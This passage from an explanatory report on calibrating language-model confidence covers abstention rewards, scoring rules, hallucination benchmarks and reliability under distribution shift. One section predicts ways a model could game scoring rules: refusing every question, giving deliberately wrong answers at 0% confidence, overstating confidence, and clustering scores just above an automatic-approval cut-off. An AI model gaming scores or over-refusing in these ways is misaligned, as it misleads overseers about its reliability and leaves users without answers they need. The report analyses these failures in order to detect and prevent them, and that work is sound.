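A reward of 0.3 removes 18 wrong answers and only 2 right ones. Raising the reward from 0.3 to 0.7 removes 15 more wrong answers, but also 15 more right ones.

Experiments with real models found a similar pattern. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Showing a model examples of suitable abstentions before this training could also help it abstain on more of the right questions, if developers apply the method carefully.

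*I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and uses incentives at answer time to encourage it to abstain. This would suit a company that rents a model and can't retrain it. The approach can also test the guessing argument, because if changing only the incentives reduces the number of false answers, missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

Human preferences may have the opposite effect. Many developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this process rewards confident answers whether or not they are right. The paper mostly synthesizes other research, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect. But its argument is consistent with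 the medical search experiment, in which first-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system again. If hedges also put raters off, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score hedged answers lower, even when those answers are wrong.

### How a model could exploit the new rules

Every scoring rule can create new ways to score well without being more useful, and the simplest is to refuse too much. A model that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood, so it would get the best possible score on any test that counted only false statements. In the table above, a reward of 0.95 for abstaining produces this model, even though it would be right 90% of the time on half of the questions. Training could make the problem worse, because a model that learns early to decline hard questions rarely attempts them and has little chance to improve. Testers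 therefore need to read coverage and error rate together, as *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) does.

A reward for calibration alone would favor deliberate errors on hard questions. If RLCR dropped the term for a right answer and kept only the squared penalty, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. An honest attempt at a hard question would nearly always incur some penalty. Under the full rule, the deliberate error still earns zero, but a model that makes an honest attempt with probability p of being right, and states p as its confidence, earns more than zero on average (p²).

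RadLE's confidence ratings may reward exaggeration. If a lower rating only reduces the points at stake, with gains and losses still equal, a model scores best by claiming full confidence in every diagnosis with more than a 50% chance of being right and declining the rest. At a 60% chance, for example, staking 10 points earns 2 on average, while staking 5 earns 1. A model trained to maximize this score would give 60% and 95% diagnoses the same rating, so a radiologist could no longer tell them apart. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty grows faster than the overstatement does.

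A fixed cut-off can distort scores in a similar way. Suppose an insurer pays claims automatically when a model's stated confidence is above 90%, and trains the model to increase the number of claims it handles without a person. The model could meet that target by stating 91% for every claim that would otherwise fall below the cut-off. Scores would cluster just above 90%, and far more than 9% of the payments in that band would be wrong. The insurer could detect this by having staff check a sample of claims from just above the cut-off. A sample of all automatic claims might include too few of these to show the problem.

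The insurer could also remove the incentive by drawing the cut-off t at random after the model states its confidence, then applying the penalty t/(1 − t) to wrong answers whose stated confidence is above t. For example, suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 90% and the draw is 75%, the answer counts and loses an average of 0.6 points. If the model states 30% and the draw is 50%, the answer doesn't count and the model misses an average gain of 0.2 points. Stating 60% avoids both kinds of loss, whatever the draw. This works in training, where errors only lose points, but live claims would still need a fixed cut-off based on real costs.

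These four kinds of gaming are predictions from the arithmetic of the scoring rules. The confident errors in RadLE 2.0 are not examples, since they lost the models points. The evidence that right-or-wrong rewards cause harm is stronger, because *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that harm as a result of actual training. Lawyers in litigation can exploit a cut-off on purpose, but a model can learn to exploit one without any intention, because training strengthens whatever behaviour the reward favours.

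### Have released models changed?

By mid-2026, some models were declining to answer more often, while others had moved in the opposite direction. According to The Decoder, Meta nearly halved the hallucination rate of Muse Spark 1.1, mainly because the model more often refused to answer rather than answer wrongly. xAI's Grok 4.5 gave significantly more false answers than its predecessor, although its factual knowledge had also improved.

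The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates that differ widely between companies on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also says that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly. The two GPT-5.5 figures add up to 143%, so they can't both be shares of all questions, but they would be consistent if the hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. GPT-5.5 would then have answered about 37% of all questions incorrectly and declined to answer about 6%.

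On that reading, GPT-5.5 guessed in most cases where it lacked the right answer, even though OpenAI researchers had published the argument against rewarding guesses before the model was released. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to answer in most such cases. The figures are second-hand and cover only one test, but a 50-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

None of this shows that benchmark penalties caused the changes. Meta may have responded to a benchmark, to customer complaints or to its own tests. RadLE 2.0 is too recent to have influenced the models it ranked. A developer could measure the effect by training two copies of a model that differ only in the penalty for wrong answers, then comparing their coverage and error rates on questions that appear in neither the training data nor the benchmark.

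## Whether confidence scores hold when conditions change

Training that rewards a model for matching its confidence to its accuracy can improve its confidence scores on questions like those it was trained on. But even scores that are perfectly calibrated on those questions can be unreliable on others, although the model itself hasn't changed.

Suppose a model codes hospital reports and gives 1,000 of them a score of 95%. Of these, 900 are routine, and the model gets 99% of them right. The other 100 are unusual, and it gets 59% of those right. That makes 950 right answers, so the score is perfectly calibrated. A second hospital installs the same model, but 40% of its reports with a score of 95% are unusual.

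| | Routine (99% right) | Unusual (59% right) | Right answers among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 900 | 100 | 950 |
| Second hospital | 600 | 400 | 830 |

At the second hospital, answers with a score of 95% are correct only 83% of the time. The error rate has more than tripled, from 5% to 17%, although the model is just as accurate on each kind of report as before. The same score covered two kinds of report on which the model's accuracy differs, and the second hospital has a different mix of them. This difference within a single score is the grouping loss that also affects model cascades.

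The mix of cases can change, and so can the form of the input, the language, and the model version behind the cut-off. Researchers have tested all four changes on language models, but almost entirely with stored test questions. The clearest failure in live use is still the cancer filter, a text classifier that moved from Seattle to Kentucky.

### A different mix of cases

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) measured the same confidence scores on three sets of factual questions. For GPT-5-mini, a score based on whether repeated answers agreed in meaning had a calibration error of 11 points on one set, 13 on another and 26 on SimpleQA, a much harder set. The score could still rank answers by how likely they were to be correct, with an AUROC between 71% and 81% on all three sets. But a developer who had checked its calibration only on the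 easier sets would have trusted it far too much on SimpleQA.

If only the base rate has changed, a simple correction may be enough. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) gives one for a conventional machine-learning model, not a language model, that predicts whether an infection will resist an antibiotic. It works in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

local odds = model's odds × (local base odds ÷ training base odds).

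Suppose 20% of infections in the training data were resistant (odds of 0.25), and 40% are resistant at a new hospital (odds of 0.67). A score of 30% has odds of 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 0.67 ÷ 0.25 corrects the score for the new hospital, giving odds of 1.14, or a probability of about 53%. The correction needs only the local resistance rate, but it assumes that resistant infections look the same in both places. It also leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it can't fix a poor ranking.

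### Missing answers and reworded options

A multiple-choice exam always includes the right answer, but a doctor may not yet have thought of the right diagnosis. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They then replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked again. The table shows the results for three of the models.

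| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal questions: right answers | 82.8% | 78.4% | 49.8% |
| Normal questions: average stated confidence | 80.9% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Right option removed: chose "insufficient information" | 19.2% | 38.2% | 23.8% |
| Right option removed: average stated confidence | 69.1% | 86.3% | 99.8% |
| Right option removed: wrong with confidence above 80% | 18.6% | 42.8% | 76.0% |

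GPT-5's calibration error rose from 4 points to 60. It picked a wrong answer more often than the other two models, but its confidence fell the most, by 12 points. Rejecting answers below 80% confidence would have stopped about three-quarters of its errors and almost none of Mistral's. The same cut-off would probably also have stopped many of GPT-5's right answers on normal questions, where its confidence averaged only 81%.

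The questions kept all their clinical information, although Tahermazandarani and colleagues present this as a test of missing information. A model that could answer the original question correctly could therefore reasonably reject the claim that the information was insufficient. "None of the above" would have been a more accurate replacement for the correct answer.

A developer can change how often a model abstains by rewording the abstention option, without changing any threshold. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested three wordings on 17 models. On questions about real cases from a medical journal, with three wrong answers and no right one, GPT-5.2 chose the abstention option about 50% of the time when it read "None of the above", 25% when it read "I don't know" and 20% when it read "I need assistance". Picking at random among the four options would have given 25%.

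Adding wrong options also made abstention less reliable. With each added option, GPT-5.2's rate of choosing "None of the above" fell three to four times as fast as its accuracy on the normal questions. Guo and colleagues recorded only the models' choices, not confidence scores, so their results don't show whether a confidence cut-off would have caught the errors.

Warnings in the prompt had little effect. Tahermazandarani and colleagues warned the models, in increasingly strong terms, that the clinical details might be incomplete. GPT-5's confidence fell by only 1 point. They interpret this as a failure to register uncertainty. But because the questions were the same, GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed, so a large drop in confidence would have made its calibration worse.

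### Other languages

Changing the language can weaken both calibration and discrimination. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open models that developers had tuned to return a probability for each option, so that other software can act on it. For each model, they chose the cut-off that gave 95% accuracy in English, then applied it to the same questions in 13 other languages.

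| Language | Change in accuracy, all answers | Change in confidence | Accuracy above the English cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | −1.6 points | −1.3 points | 93.8% |
| Spanish | −1.8 | −0.9 | 93.4% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

Confidence fell in every language, but on average only half as much as accuracy. In Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers doubled from 5% to 10%, even though the models accepted fewer answers. The confidence scores also ranked answers somewhat worse in Tamil, with an AUROC of 85%, compared with 90% on the same questions in English. On reasoning questions, however, confidence and accuracy both fell by 1.4 points, so the scores remained about as well calibrated as in English.

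How much accuracy a model lost in Tamil depended more on its underlying model than on its place on an English leaderboard. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 points, while the other 17 lost 3 to 6. The way a test is translated also affects the scores. On the same questions from one reading test, the models got 94.1% right when people had translated the text and 97.7% right when a language model had. A company that translates its English test set with a language model may therefore underestimate how much accuracy its model loses in the other language.

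The losses were much larger in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026), which tested seven older open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in 16 African languages. On translated exam questions, the AUROC of token probability was 82% in English and 60% in the African languages. If a model had to keep its error rate as low as in English, it could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions.

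Recalibration could not raise that share, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. But the poor ranking may not be entirely due to language. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, which made the models as inaccurate in English as in the African languages, the gap in AUROC almost disappeared. When he compared questions of equal difficulty in English, most of the gap remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages. The scores may therefore be weaker in these languages, or the questions may be harder for the models.

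*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that language still predicts calibration error after adjusting for accuracy, though the effect depends on how researchers obtain the confidence score.

People also react differently to the same degree of confidence in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou prompted GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt when answering exam questions. Bilingual participants, 45 for each language paired with English, then saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI answer, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up.

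| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| People who relied on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| The two multiplied | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The last row estimates how often a strongly worded answer would be wrong and a person would rely on it anyway. For GPT-4o, this risk was almost 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but people also relied on hedged answers more often, so the extra hedges offered less protection than an English speaker might expect. The estimate combines error rates on exam questions with reliance rates on trivia questions, and no participant saw a complete wrong answer.

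### A new model behind the same cut-off

Companies often replace a model but keep the same prompt and cut-off. Guo (2026) tested the effect of this in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, using papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. Each model rated papers from 1 to 4, and a rating of 3 or 4 counted as a vote to accept. On 183 randomly chosen papers, replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5 lowered the share accepted by 52 percentage points. On 60 papers, replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Hydrogen lowered it by 53 points.

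The order of the papers changed much less than the ratings did. On another 57 papers, the shares the two Opus versions accepted differed by 44 percentage points, but their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.9 between two runs of the same version. An organiser who took the top 30% of each version's ranking would therefore get more similar results than one who accepted every paper rated 3 or above. But when the models were told to accept about 30% of a smaller sample, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

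These ratings describe the quality of a paper, not the model's confidence in its judgement. The papers were real and still under review, but no model decided whether to accept them. The conference had not yet announced its decisions, so the test shows that Opus 5.5 is harsher but doesn't show that it is more accurate.

Updating a model can also ruin its ranking of the items it scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in version 3.1's top 30% dropped out of the top group. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal and could list the proposal's defects, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the failure.

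Zhang and Yang recommend a different remedy for each kind of change. If all the scores have moved up or down but their order is intact, the user can recalibrate them. If the order has changed, the user has to score the old cases again with the new model. If the new model gives nearly every case the same score, the user should not adopt it for that task. About 200 test calls on cases of known quality are usually enough to identify which change has occurred, though they have confirmed this rule on only two other pairs of models.

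After a language model is updated, the new version's confidence does not reliably show which answers have got worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that worked in every setting.

### A guarantee and its condition

Conformal prediction sets a cut-off with a mathematical guarantee. The system returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

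To set this up for multiple-choice questions, a developer collects n questions with known answers. The error score for each question is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The developer sorts these scores from lowest to highest and picks the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 99 questions, that is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the system responds to each new question with every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 20%.

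The guarantee holds if the new question is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, which means that every order of the 100 questions is equally likely. The new question's error score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true even for a poor model, which returns larger sets.

However, the guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 99% of routine hospital reports and 59% of unusual ones. They meet a 95% target at the first hospital, where 10% of reports are unusual, but reach only 83% at the second, where 40% are. The guarantee does not hold at the second hospital because its reports are not exchangeable with those used to set the cut-off.

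*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a cut-off set on questions from one subject still works on another, using 16 older open models and all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model missed the 90% target on some pairs, and several missed it on more than half.

Changing the settings used to run a model can break the guarantee of conformal prediction. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions and the trained models the same and changed only the numerical precision, which companies lower to save memory, and the temperature, which controls how often a model picks its most likely answers. On a hard set of exam questions, the answer sets for eight small models met the target of containing the right answer 90% of the time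 when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings differed, the sets contained the right answer only 64% of the time on average, and 51% in the worst case.

Lowering the temperature can push the right answer below a cut-off, because halving the temperature squares the ratio between two probabilities. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 86% and the right one 14%, a ratio of about 6 to 1. At half the temperature, the ratio is about 36 to 1 and the right answer's probability falls below 3%, so a cut-off of 10% that used to include the right answer now excludes it. The effect varied widely between tasks, and for choosing actions on a phone the average result stayed within a few points of the target. Using the most cautious cut-off from all the settings restored the target in nearly every test, but it made the answer sets larger.

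The guarantee applies to the error rate across all the sets, so it doesn't limit the error rate when a system acts only on sets that contain a single answer. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *SHIFT-JEV* on three small models, with unfamiliar topics, changed proportions of answers and altered options. The error rate among the accepted answers exceeded a 10% target in 9 to 14 of 27 tests, depending on the model.

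Saeed and colleagues also tried a method that controls this error rate directly. They trained a small model to predict errors from several signs of uncertainty, then tested cut-offs on separate labelled cases, from strict to lenient. They stopped when they could no longer be statistically confident that the error rate was below 10%. The error rate exceeded this target in 3 to 5 of the 27 tests. This is clearly better, but the method's guarantee also requires exchangeable cases, so it doesn't formally apply to changes the developer has never seen.

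### What reweighting and local labels recover

If the developer can recognize the unusual cases, reweighting can correct for a new mix without labels from the new site. In the hospital example, unusual reports make up 10% of cases at the first hospital and 40% at the second, so each one in the first hospital's test data gets a weight of 4. Routine reports make up 90% and 60%, so each gets a weight of 2/3. The weighted accuracy is then 60% × 99% + 40% × 59%, or 83%, which is the correct figure for the second hospital.

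For free text, nobody has a list of which questions are unusual. Lin and colleagues converted each question into numbers that represent its meaning, then trained a classifier to tell questions in the old subject from those in the new one. They gave more weight to old questions that resembled new ones. This raised the typical share of sets containing the right answer for all 16 models, with the largest gains where the standard method had failed worst. The sets became modestly larger.

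Reweighting reduces the amount of useful data. With the weights above, a standard formula shows that 1,000 reports from the first hospital are equivalent to only about 500 unweighted ones, because the 100 unusual reports are weighted so heavily. Reweighting also assumes that the model is as accurate on unusual reports at the second hospital as at the first. If the model got only 40% of the unusual reports right at the second hospital, its true accuracy there would be 75%, but the reweighted estimate would still be 83%.

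Using labelled local cases avoids that assumption. When Du and colleagues set a new cut-off for each language, accepted answers were 93.7% accurate with 50 labelled questions, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500, against a target of 95%. But keeping to the target reduced coverage to an average of 73% across the other languages and 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English.

The researchers also used the same 500 questions to recalibrate the scores for each language, which reduced the average calibration error from 4.1 points to 2.9. Applying the English correction to the other languages made the models underconfident instead.

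### Monitoring in live use

Calibration can get worse while accuracy stays the same. If a model remains right 90% of the time but its average confidence rises from 90% to 97%, a chart of its accuracy shows no change, yet more of its errors pass the confidence cut-off. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI systems deteriorate, describes a monitor that updates the calibration curve as patients' outcomes arrive and raises an alarm when the calibration error exceeds a limit. Outcomes can take months, so another method estimates calibration from patterns in new patients' data, such as their average risk score.

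Some changes can be detected without knowing whether the predictions were correct. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of labels their models predicted in each window of 50 cases with the usual mix. In simulated streams, this caught 95 to 99% of changes in how often each label was the right answer. Monitors of confidence and of the text's meaning had missed these changes because each case still looked ordinary and only the proportions were different. The comparison doesn't show whether errors have increased, so someone still has to check.

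*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of labelled cases, running it before and after each change of model or settings, and returning to the old version if reliability drops materially. *RADE* (2026) adds a simple measure, the share of requests for which the outcome changes, for example from answering to deferring. If an update moves 40 of 1,000 cases from automatic handling to review and another 40 the other way, coverage stays the same, but the measure is 8%, and staff can look at those 80 cases. The measure can't detect a right answer that has become wrong if the system still accepts it.

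Testing on a fixed set also can't reveal a change in the cases the model receives. If the second hospital kept testing the model on the first hospital's reports, it would find 95% accuracy every time. It needs to label a random sample of its own accepted reports. A sample of 100 would usually be enough to reveal a fall from 95% to 83%, since it would contain about 17 errors instead of 5. The hospital would need roughly 1,000 to detect a fall from 95% to 93%, which is about as large as the average loss across the languages Du and colleagues tested.
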